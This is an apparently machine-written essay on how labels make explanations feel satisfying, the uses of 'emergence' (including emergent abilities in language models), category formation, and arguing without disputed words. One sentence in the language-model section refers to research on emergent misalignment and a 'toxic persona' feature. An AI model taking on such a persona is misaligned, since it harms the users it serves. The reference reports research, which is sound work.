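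Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested Molière's joke. Each participant read about a person who had behaved oddly. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office because a colleague jokingly told him to. Half the participants learned that Randy has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half learned that he has "Depathapy", a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The researchers had made up the word, so no participant could have known anything about it.

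The 160 participants rated the explanation 4.40 on average with the name and 3.40 without it, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also blamed the person less when the tendency had a name. In a second experiment, with 160 new people, both versions described the tendency as part of "a condition", and the version with the name was still rated higher, at 4.39 to 3.58. In a third, again with 160 people, both versions stated that the condition *causes* the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign that some underlying cause exists, so the name adds nothing once they have been told there is one.

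Their table of averages gives 4.08 and 3.74 for the third experiment, which would mean that a good part of the effect remained. The second figure is probably a misprint, because the statistical tests they report fit an average of about 4.3.

*The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), a Russian replication with 314 people, again found that the name made the explanation more satisfying. The name did not make people more inclined to believe in a common cause, which counts somewhat against the original interpretation. The Russian researchers suspect that the strange word leads readers to think the story is about an illness and then apply what they know about illnesses. When the researchers asked another group to recall the stories a week later, people tended to forget "Depathapy" and write "disease" or "kleptomania" instead.

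Either inference is reasonable enough, because doctors often know something about the cause of a disease that has a name. Giffin and colleagues point out that even the dormitive virtue was less empty than it looks, since the medieval scholars Molière was mocking used such terms for real powers inside an object. Attributing a dormitive virtue to opium at least places the cause of the patient's sleep in the opium rather than in something else, such as the doctor's soothing voice.

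People also judge an explanation partly by whether others use its label. In four experiments, Hemmatian and Sloman (*Explaining without Information*) found that participants rated explanations as less comprehensive and less natural when the label was not in common use in a community, even if it merely named the thing to be explained. The same was true when a group of experts had coined the label. In the last two experiments, most participants could not report that common use had affected their judgement. Hemmatian and Sloman argue that people rely on common use because the community often does have useful information, and that the habit persists when it has none. Mysterious answers may spread this way, with each person who repeats the word making it sound a little more like knowledge to the next.

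In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo reported nine experiments with 6,698 people that give some support to Yudkowsky's advice to ask the next question. They gave people circular explanations, for instance that crushed candy can give off light because somebody crushes it. Adding jargon about colliding charged leptons and the like raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, from an average of 2.81. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" worked as well. In complete explanations, which described every step between cause and effect, added jargon made the text harder to follow and no more satisfying. People noticed the gap in a circular explanation in plain words, but assumed that jargon filled it.

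The effect shrank when Cruz and Lombrozo asked a follow-up question that only a reader of the complete explanation could answer. It also shrank when participants had to write an explanation themselves, which lowered their satisfaction with the jargon-filled version by 0.42 points. They had no training in rationality and needed only a prompt, but in ordinary life somebody has to think of the question first.

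### The case against "emergence"

Modern readers find it easy to laugh at phlogiston, but scientists still use the word "emergent". They call a system's behaviour emergent when it comes from the interaction of many simpler parts. *The Futility of Emergence*, by Yudkowsky, criticises the use of this word as an explanation. He accepts the verb in claims such as "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms", because quantum electrodynamics describes those interactions in detail and people can judge that description on its merits. He objects to "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" as an explanation in its own right. He argues that the definition, read literally, covers everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent explains it no better than saying that it isn't a quark.

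He offers a two-step substitution test. The first step is to delete the word, so that "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". The second is to replace "emergent" with "magical". If someone who believed the new sentence would expect exactly the same observations as someone who believed the original, "emergent" added nothing.

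*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* applies the test to "recursive", a word that nobody considers empty. A recursive algorithm solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Deleting the word from "Quicksort is a recursive algorithm" removes information about quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, even though the full sentence doesn't explain how to write the program. According to the reply, "emergent" also narrows the possibilities, because someone who calls consciousness emergent predicts that single neurons are not conscious to any degree.

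The result of the test therefore depends on how the listener understands the word and what they already believe. Panpsychists, who hold that even particles have a trace of consciousness, would be surprised if consciousness turned out to be emergent in this sense, but most neurologists would not, because they never thought single neurons were conscious.

A commenter called gjm then showed that this definition is weak. If an emergent property is one that the whole has and its parts lack, then weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of a human brain. People who want to exclude such trivial cases add that the property must be radically new or different in kind from the parts' properties, but these conditions are about as vague as the word they are meant to clarify. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky's 2009 answer, written after Eric Raymond had defended the word. Yudkowsky wrote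 that many people had told him it has a useful meaning, "And it's a different meaning every time."

This is a good reason to ask speakers what they mean, but it doesn't refute any of the meanings. *Is Emergence Magic?* argues that Yudkowsky attacked weak versions of the idea and ignored its leading proponents. Two of those proponents had made definite claims well before 2007.

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns inside out tens of billions of times a second and so has no lasting orientation. Heavier molecules invert more slowly. A sugar molecule keeps its left- or right-handed form, although the laws that govern its atoms are the same for both forms. In very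 large collections of atoms such broken symmetries become sharp, as when a liquid freezes into a crystal. Physicists need concepts for them that they would not need for a single atom, and experimenters can measure all of these effects.

When a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, Yudkowsky agreed, and added that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too. The label fits both metals that superconduct and metals that don't, so it doesn't explain the difference. Physicists explain why cold lead loses its electrical resistance with a theory of how electrons pair up, and calling the result emergent adds nothing to that theory.

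The philosopher Mark Bedau gave "emergence" an exact meaning in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the starting and outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. Bedau's examples come from the Game of Life, a grid whose cells are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, takes 1,103 steps to settle down. People found that number by running the rules. Anyone who calls the outcome weakly emergent claims that there is no shortcut, and would be wrong if somebody discovered one.

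Greene takes a different kind of example from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In the board game Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it and leaving no open space inside. A group with two separate holes, or eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both in one move. The rulebook doesn't mention eyes, but players who understand them can predict, without working through the moves, whether a group will survive. This is nearly the reverse of weak emergence, because Bedau reserves that term for outcomes that nobody can derive by a short argument, whereas the Go player has such an argument. Either idea passes the substitution test once the speaker has stated it, but the word "emergent" alone leaves the listener to guess which one the speaker means.

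### Emergent abilities in language models

The argument became practical in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of cases. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and then improved quickly. The definition passes the substitution test because it describes a curve that could have had another shape, but it doesn't explain why the curve has the shape it does.

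Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo proposed an explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a few letters or digits. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the scorer accepts only a perfect answer. The probability of a correct answer is then *p* to the tenth power:

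0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A model that gets half its tokens right would produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts and would usually score zero on a test of a hundred such questions. If per-token accuracy rises steadily as models grow, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, without any sudden change in the models.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic, giving partial credit based on how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

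Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that all-or-nothing scores could disguise gradual progress. The steep curve is still real even if another score gives a smooth one, since somebody who needs a sum can't use an answer with nine correct digits out of ten. The calculation is mainly useful because researchers who can measure *p* in small models and see how fast it rises can estimate when complete answers will start to come out right. The estimate is rough because errors are not independent. A model that has misunderstood how to carry digits is likely to get several of them wrong together.

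Some jumps in ability seem to remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. On several tests, including one of school math problems, models of different sizes scored at about the level of guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, then began to improve. The same pattern appeared with scores that give partial credit. The threshold helps predict when an ability will appear, but it doesn't explain what changes in the model at that point.

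People still use the word "emergence" loosely. *"Emergence" isn't an explanation, it's a prayer* gives the example of people who use it to explain how transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, seem to understand language. *Emergence Spirals* (2025) defends the concept against Yudkowsky but agrees that it needs quantitative measures.

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell set a stricter requirement in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They argue that in the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a few large-scale variables can stand in for a vast number of small-scale ones. For example, an engineer can predict what a gas will do from its pressure, volume and temperature, without following any of the molecules. Researchers who attribute an emergent ability to a model should therefore find a change in how it works inside, and a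 simpler description of that change that predicts the model's behaviour. A jump in test scores is not evidence of emergence in this sense, and neither is an ability the model's makers did not plan. By this standard, the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found is a better start on explaining emergent misalignment than the name is.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic came fairly close to meeting the requirement in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They studied how models learn to use text that appeared earlier in the same document. This skill improves abruptly during a short period early in training, when components called induction heads form. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it, so if "Urbain Le Verrier" has appeared once, "Le Verrier" becomes more likely after the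 next "Urbain". When the researchers disabled these heads in small models, much of the skill disappeared.

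## How the mind sorts things into categories

Unlike "dormitive virtue", most ordinary nouns let a listener predict things the speaker didn't mention. Someone who hears that there is a bird in the kitchen can expect feathers, a beak and flapping. Such predictions are possible only because the things a noun covers are alike in many ways.

### Clusters in thingspace

Yudkowsky pictures similarity as closeness in thingspace, an imagined space in which each object is a point and each measurable property is a dimension. His example in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008) is a robin. Its mass is one coordinate, its volume is another, and its DNA supplies millions more. Heavier robins are usually bigger, so robins lie nearly along a line in the dimensions of mass and volume. If someone plotted every bird in the world, robins, sparrows and pigeons would form a dense centre, with birds of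 prey close by and penguins and ostriches farther out.

Yudkowsky argues that a cluster may have no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, properties that every member has and nothing else has. On an older view, which goes back to Aristotle, a word's meaning is a list of such conditions. Yudkowsky thinks a definition of birds need only direct the listener to the right part of the space, as "feathered flying things" does even though it leaves out penguins. People already accept such exceptions. Humans have ten fingers, but nobody concludes that a man who has lost one isn't human. Wittgenstein had made much the same point in the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he looked for something common to all games and found only overlapping similarities, like those among members of a family.

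Distance in this space depends on which dimensions are included and how they are scaled. Whether a robin lies closer to a pigeon or to a bat depends on how much a difference in mass counts relative to a difference in colour. Measuring mass in grams instead of kilograms stretches that dimension a thousandfold. Statisticians often rescale every dimension to the same spread, but this is a convention, and it doesn't tell them which dimensions to include. Yudkowsky's map of the birds uses a distance chosen to match the similarities humans perceive, so its clusters partly reflect human perception. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had already worked out a related theory in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), in which a natural concept is a convex region, meaning that if two objects fall under it, so does everything between them.

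### Bleggs and rubes

In *Disguised Queries* (2008), Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a factory job sorting objects from a conveyor belt. Susan, the senior sorter, explains that blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and go in one bin, while red cubes are "rubes" and go in the other. The new worker notices that bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Then a purple egg arrives. It doesn't fit the definition of a blegg, but it is furry and flexible, and Susan tells the worker that it is a blegg.

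The factory sorts the objects because bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium. Defining "blegg" as an object that contains vanadium would suit that purpose. Susan adds that about 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium, and these belong in the rube bin. But nearly all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow as often as the others, so anyone who wants to predict whether an object will glow should treat them as bleggs.

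"Is it a blegg?" therefore has different answers depending on what the worker wants to know. Yudkowsky calls this a disguised query, a question about category membership that stands in for some other question. He suggests that people who insist atheism is a religion are usually arguing about something else, such as whether atheists reason better than believers or are less prone to violence. Somebody could investigate either question, but the dictionary definition of "religion" is irrelevant to both.

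### What the label lets people infer

The sorter's inference has a simple mathematical form called naive Bayes. Suppose that bleggs and rubes are equally common, and that the properties have these probabilities:

| Property | If it is a blegg | If it is a rube |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Egg-shaped | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Glows in the dark | 0.90 | 0.02 |

A blue object is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely if it is a blegg as if it is a rube, and the same goes for an egg-shaped one. The method multiplies these ratios:

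19 × 19 = 361

The odds are 361 to 1 that a blue egg is a blegg, a probability of about 0.997. The chance that it glows is then

0.997 × 0.90 + 0.003 × 0.02 ≈ 0.90

Before the sorter looks at the object, the chance that it glows is 46%. Colour alone raises the chance to about 86%, and colour and shape together raise it to 90%. For a blue cube, the likelihood ratios for colour and shape cancel, so the chance returns to 46%.

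The multiplication is correct only if colour and shape are independent within each category, so that someone who knows an object is a blegg learns nothing about its shape from its colour. If the blue pigment also made objects egg-shaped, the sorter would be counting one piece of evidence twice, and the odds would be closer to 19 to 1. Yudkowsky concedes in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008) that the assumption "usually isn't quite true", but it saves a great deal of work. A person who learns that something speaks Chinese can infer that it is human, and from this that it probably wears clothes and that hemlock would poison it, without keeping a separate rule for every pair of properties. Yudkowsky adds that a small neural network with one central unit for the category, the kind he used in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, can carry out exactly this calculation.

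How much one property reveals about another is their mutual information. The definition uses entropy, written *H*, which for equally likely possibilities is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which is the case:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

*Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008) illustrates mutual information with two variables, X and Y. X has eight equally likely states, so finding its state takes three yes-or-no questions. Y has four, so it takes two. If X and Y are always both odd or both even, only 16 of the 32 combinations can occur, and four questions are enough to find both states. The mutual information is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit, which means that knowing X saves one question about Y.

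In the factory, colour and shape have about 0.55 bits of mutual information. An object is both blue and egg-shaped 45% of the time, compared with 25% if the two properties had the same overall frequencies but were unrelated. Yudkowsky argues that a combination of properties is worth a short word when it occurs more often than it would by chance, or when it helps predict something further. He invents "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. If these traits don't go together more often than chance, and wiggins share nothing else, such as a taste for ketchup, the word saves no effort. Yudkowsky even calls it a lie, because he thinks anyone who coins a word implicitly promises that it will help people make inferences.

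### What psychologists found

Thingspace is a claim about objects. It takes experiments to find out whether human categories work this way, and psychologists had been running them for more than thirty years when Yudkowsky wrote.

Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis published *Family Resemblances* in 1975, taking their title from Wittgenstein. They had 400 students list the attributes of items from six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, with 20 items in each. Four of the categories had just one attribute common to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Even the shared attributes often couldn't define a category, since people eat fruit but also eat other things. Rosch and Mervis then scored each item by how widely the other members of its category shared its attributes. These scores correlated between 0.84 and 0.94 with other people's ratings of how typical the items were.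 The five most typical fruits had 16 attributes in common, while the five least typical had none.

These results fit a theory in which the mind stores a prototype, a summary of what a category's members are usually like, and compares new objects with it. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people remember particular examples instead. Their context model compares two items property by property, with a factor of 1 for each match and a factor *s* between 0 and 1 for each difference, and multiplies the factors to get the similarity. The chance that someone puts an item in category A is its total similarity to the remembered members of A, divided by its total similarity to all remembered items.

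They tested the model with objects that had four properties, each with two values, for example large or small. Writing the values as 1 and 0, the groups were:

- Group A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Group B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The most common value of every property in group A is 1, so its prototype is 1111. Item 1110 matches the prototype on three properties and 1010 on only two, so a prototype theory implies that 1110 should be easier to learn. But 1010 differs by a single property from two other members of A and from no member of B, whereas 1110 differs by a single property from one other member of A and two members of B. With *s* = 0.2 for every property, the context model gives a 92% chance of sorting 1010 correctly and a 76% chance for 1110. As the context model predicts, Medin and Schaffer's participants made fewer mistakes with 1010.

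Robert Nosofsky extended the model in 1986 to properties that vary by degrees. In a common form of his version, the similarity of objects *x* and *y* is

s(x, y) = exp(−c × Σ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|)

where each *wₖ* is the attention a person gives to property *k*, and *c* is how quickly similarity falls with distance. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, Medin and Schaffer's rule is a special case. Nosofsky had two people learn 16 semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. They learned to identify each semicircle individually, and also to sort the set into two groups in several different ways. He could predict their sorting from how often they had mistaken one semicircle for another, provided he let the attention weights change with the task. The same two people were in effect using a differently stretched space for each way of sorting.

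Exemplar models are not universally accepted. In 2000, J. David Smith and John Paul Minda reanalysed 30 sets of results from the nine-item design. They argued that it encourages people to memorise the items, because there are so few and those in each group have so little in common. In their earlier experiments with larger categories, a prototype model did better early in learning.

Typicality ratings can't prove that a category lacks necessary and sufficient conditions. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman (1983) asked people how good various numbers were as examples of an odd number, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7. The number 3 scored 1.6 on average and 447 scored 3.7. Among even numbers, 4 scored 1.1 and 106 scored 3.9. In another of their experiments, everyone first agreed that odd numbers don't come in degrees, then still rated some as better examples than others. People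 ranked these examples even though "odd number" has a sharp definition, so typicality ratings for birds don't prove that "bird" lacks one. The better evidence for that is the failure of Rosch and Mervis's students to find attributes common to all the members, though they might not have thought of the right ones.

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Gregory Murphy and Medin argued that similarity alone cannot explain categories. A plum and a lawnmower share any number of properties: both weigh less than ten tonnes, neither can hear, and both are in the solar system. Satosi Watanabe had proved that any two distinct objects share the same number of properties if every logical combination of properties counts equally. Something must first determine which properties matter, and Murphy and Medin argued that people's theories about the world do this. For example, someone who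 sees a party guest jump into a swimming pool fully clothed concludes that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did, even though nobody lists jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people.

Lance Rips showed in a 1989 experiment that people can judge similarity and category membership differently. He described a round object about three inches across, halfway in size between a US quarter and a pizza. People said it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that quarters are made in one size. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman later found this difference only among participants who had to explain their thinking aloud, so people may rely on similarity when nobody asks for reasons.

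Yudkowsky's claim that ordinary words pick out clusters without strict definitions holds up reasonably well, as long as it is based on shared attributes and allows for words like "odd number". The disguised query is better supported, since Nosofsky's participants changed which properties they attended to when the task changed. The evidence fits the single central unit in Yudkowsky's network less well. Applied to Medin and Schaffer's groups, naive Bayes gives odds of about 6.6 to 1 in favour of A for item 1110 and 4.4 to 1 for 1010, assuming equal priors, but people found 1010 easier. Yudkowsky offered his network only as something vaguely like the brain, so this corrects the illustration more than the argument. The weakest claim is that the clusters come first and that people form categories by observing them. Murphy and Medin's example of a plum and a lawnmower shows that people need some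 idea of which properties to count before they can observe clusters.

### Whether boundaries are free choices

If purposes decide which properties count, perhaps people may draw categories wherever they like. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, came close to this view in his essay *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014; recorded by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). The essay begins with atheists who try to refute the Bible by pointing out that the "big fish" that swallowed Jonah was a whale, and that whales aren't fish. Alexander replies that the ancient Hebrews would not have been wrong to call a whale a fish even if they had sequenced its genome. Their word *dag* grouped the creatures that swim in the sea, which suited their purposes.

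He imagines King Solomon with one ministry for *dag* and another for land animals. Whaling needs boats, nets and harbours, so whales belong with the first ministry, and a biologist who had them transferred would only cause trouble. A contributor to *Are some categories ("whales as mammals") more useful than others* cites these ministries as an example of how a category that is more useful for one purpose need not be more useful for another. Another example from the same discussion is the list of nine moving bodies that Indian astronomers recognised: the Sun, the Moon, the five visible planets, and the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. The two points are not bodies, but eclipses happen near them, so the list was useful for predicting eclipses but a less promising start for discovering Kepler's laws.

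Alexander compares categories to national borders. In a passage quoted in *Borders Are Subjective*, he considers a diplomat dividing land between Israel and Palestine. No border is the correct one. Some proposals would be stupid because they fail to bring peace or leave a country in pieces, but they would not be *false*. He applied this mainly to transgender people, arguing that if category boundaries cannot be false, then sparing people distress by using the category they prefer is a legitimate reason to draw the boundary that way.

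Zack M. Davis, a programmer who writes on LessWrong, replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) and at greater length in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). He uses fish and factory parts as examples and leaves the politics aside. He accepts that dolphins cluster with fish by body shape and habitat, and with mammals by blood, lungs and descent, and sees no contradiction in this. But he denies that categories are like national borders. The United States could buy Alaska without affecting anyone's ability to infer longitude from latitude, but a boundary in thingspace represents a model that predicts some properties from others, so moving it changes the predictions.

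Davis grants that an oddly shaped category can carry as much information, in bits, as a compact one, but the compact one helps more when an approximate answer is useful. In his example, a number is chosen at random from 1 to 8. Learning that it is even rules out half the possibilities, and so does learning that it is 4 or less. Davis compares the two using the expected squared error, which is the average squared gap between the best guess and the number. This error starts at 5.25. Learning whether the number is even lowers it only to 5, while learning whether it is 4 or less lowers it to 1.25.

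Davis does the same for a version of the blegg factory, with scores for blueness and egg shape and a reading for vanadium. The error is 13.63 when the sorter knows nothing about the object, 1.38 when the sorter is told its ordinary category, and 4.12 when the label follows a squiggly boundary instead. Without blueness, the figures are 6.94, 0.69 and 1.81. The choice of properties depends on values. "Poison" groups chemicals that have little in common except their effect on human bodies, and a mind that didn't care about humans would have no use for the word. But Davis says that once people have settled what they want to predict, the data determine which category predicts it best.

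Davis asks why someone would prefer the squiggly boundary even though it makes predictions less accurate. In his story, the engineer who programs the sorting machine also owns a share in the supplier, which gets $2 for each object labelled a blegg and $1 for each rube. Widening the definition of "blegg" slightly makes the engineer richer and the factory's predictions worse. Davis compares this to a seller who delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver ones with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. The seller might be lying, or might use "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers. A buyer who knows how unreliable the seller is, or knows the private definition, expects the same amounts of gold and silver either way. Davis concludes that choosing a less accurate category works like lying a certain share of the time.

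A commenter on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* objected that a speaker who is open about an unusual definition deceives no one, because listeners can still draw the right conclusions. Davis replied by asking whether a habitual liar's lies stop being deceptive if listeners know how often the liar lies. The cases seem to differ in a way the commenter had mentioned, since listeners can learn which objects get the unusual label from an openly stated definition but not from a known rate of lying.

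Alexander and Davis agree that categories serve purposes and that some serve them badly, but they disagree about benefits unrelated to prediction. Alexander counts these benefits when deciding where to draw a category's boundary. Davis replies that pursuing them makes other people's predictions worse, often without their noticing, and that a speaker who makes this trade should admit it. A defender of Alexander can answer that people also use words to show respect or assign legal rights, and that expected squared error doesn't measure how well a word serves those purposes. Davis grants that philosophy alone cannot settle which definition is right when people disagree about which properties count. His example is whether plant-based substitutes are "real" meat, where animal advocates and carnivores want to use the word for different purposes.

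The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* argues that no biologist could discover what a fish is, but asks whether there might still be a good reason to teach children that whales aren't fish. In June 2021 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued on Twitter that if "fish" has to mean a complete branch of the family tree, then mammals are fish too, since they descend from fish. Davis responded with *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*. Soares later said that the thread was largely a joke and that he mostly agreed with the reply.

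In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis explains why descent should matter even to people who aren't biologists. Dolphins and sharks have similar shapes because both live in water, but that resemblance is limited to traits that help with swimming. Common descent affects thousands of traits, including many that nobody has measured yet, so a category based on it will probably stay useful when new questions arise. Solomon's ministers had no such questions, so they could safely ignore descent.

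### Whether other minds would find the same clusters

Davis's calculations start from a list of properties that somebody has already chosen. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* that choosing the properties is most of the problem, and that "clusters in thingspace" is a metaphor for something more basic. He proposed conditional independence. Let *x₁* to *xₙ* be individual trees and Λ a summary of everything that any of them could reveal about the others. Then

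P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)

Someone who has never seen a tree can learn a lot about the second one from the first. If they already had a full summary of what trees have in common, they would learn nothing about the second from the first. Wentworth takes the word "tree" to point to this summary. Naive Bayes makes the same assumption about the properties of one object, treating each as uninformative about the others once the object's category is known. Wentworth applies the assumption to many objects, given what they have in common.

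Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world can be summarized in much less information than a full description would take, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same summaries, including the ones behind everyday human words. He also expects natural concepts to be discrete, with no continuous series of slightly different concepts of "tree" that would all work equally well. This would explain how a child can learn the word from a few examples and mean the same thing by it as everyone else. Wentworth allows that people can also fix a word's meaning by passing a law.

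Davis asked where the properties come from if a mind starts with only the pixels from a camera. Wentworth replied that the mind can look for transformations of the pixels that make parts of the picture conditionally independent, then repeat the search on the results. Another commenter doubted that this was enough and suspected that brains start with built-in assumptions, such as that flat images come from a three-dimensional scene. If so, people might agree on what counts as a tree because they share a brain design, and their agreement would be little evidence about how other minds categorize things.

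Researchers can test this by training neural networks with different designs on different data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that as networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even when one has learned from images and the other from text. They suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms.

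One of their tests used about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the same ten pictures. The overlap was larger for better language models, but it reached only about 16%, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

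Huh and colleagues describe the shared model in terms of pointwise mutual information, which for two events *a* and *b* is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Mutual information is the average of this quantity over all possible pairs. In the blegg factory, the mutual information between "blue" and "egg-shaped" is about 0.86 bits. A network that had learned such values for everything would have recorded exactly the correlations that Yudkowsky says make a word worth having.

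Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each item. For two unrelated representations of *n* items, with *d₁* and *d₂* uncorrelated values each, the total squared covariance between them averages *d₁d₂*/(*n* − 1), which is far from zero in a wide network. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to have a close match by chance.

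To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that a picture of a cat might be paired with the caption for a bridge, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations largely disappeared. The networks' representations still matched significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

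This is a mixed result for thingspace. The agreement that survived is about which things resemble each other, and shared categories require at least that much. But two networks can place many of the same things near each other and still divide the space into different groups, so the result doesn't support Wentworth's further claim that natural concepts are separate. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the representations are supposed to be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing in part that the underlying reality is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

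*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't establish that two models represent the same thing, because both may have picked up the same spurious correlation. For example, two networks might both group photographs of cows together because most of them contain grass. The essay suggests looking at how a model uses its representations in a task.

A further difficulty is that the networks in the picture-and-caption test learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, so some of the networks' agreement could come from what people tend to notice and name. A network that learned from the results of its own actions would depend less on those choices, but according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to test whether models that predict the effects of actions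 also converge.

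## Arguing without the disputed word

People may never notice that they draw their categories differently, because they often use the same word for them. In Hasbro's party game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words on the card. Yudkowsky adapted the game for arguments in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). Tabooing a word means stating a claim without using it or any synonym.

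### The taboo procedure

Both sides give up the disputed word and its short synonyms, and they may not coin a new word to replace it. Each then describes what someone would observe and what happens inside the thing under discussion to produce those observations. If a word in one of the descriptions causes trouble, they stop using that word too. In the argument about the falling tree, Albert would talk about vibrations instead of a "sound". If Barry disputed "vibrations", Albert could talk about pressure waves in the air, and if Barry disputed "waves", Albert could write down the wave equation.

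The tree argument ends there, because the tree can make the vibrations Albert means even if, as Barry says, nobody hears them. But barring a word can also reveal a disagreement that nobody had noticed. Suppose Albert and Barry both say Socrates is human, but Albert calls people human only if hemlock would kill them, while Barry calls them human only if it wouldn't. They agree on the sentence but expect opposite things when Socrates drinks hemlock. More realistically, Yudkowsky imagined asking a group of futurists whether AI would arrive within thirty years. He guessed that at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" and "think", they might find that they expected quite different things.

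Yudkowsky contrasts this with the usual advice to define one's terms. A person who defines a word goes on using it, along with everything they associate with it, and the definition may contain words that are just as unclear. Someone who defines free will as the power to decide for oneself has only moved the difficulty to "decide". Yudkowsky therefore suggests that anyone who bars "free will" should also bar "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible". He thinks barring words works much better than defining them, but admits that it takes more effort.

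Replacing a word with its definition can expose an empty argument. One example is the syllogism "All humans are mortal, Socrates is human, therefore Socrates is mortal." If "human" means a mortal, featherless biped, the second premise becomes "Socrates is a mortal, featherless biped", which nobody can know without already knowing that Socrates is mortal.

Sometimes mathematics can replace the word altogether. In the follow-up essay, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, Yudkowsky points out that Bayes' rule describes evidence without such words as "supports" or "proves". An observation E is evidence for a hypothesis H when

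P(E | H) > P(E | not H)

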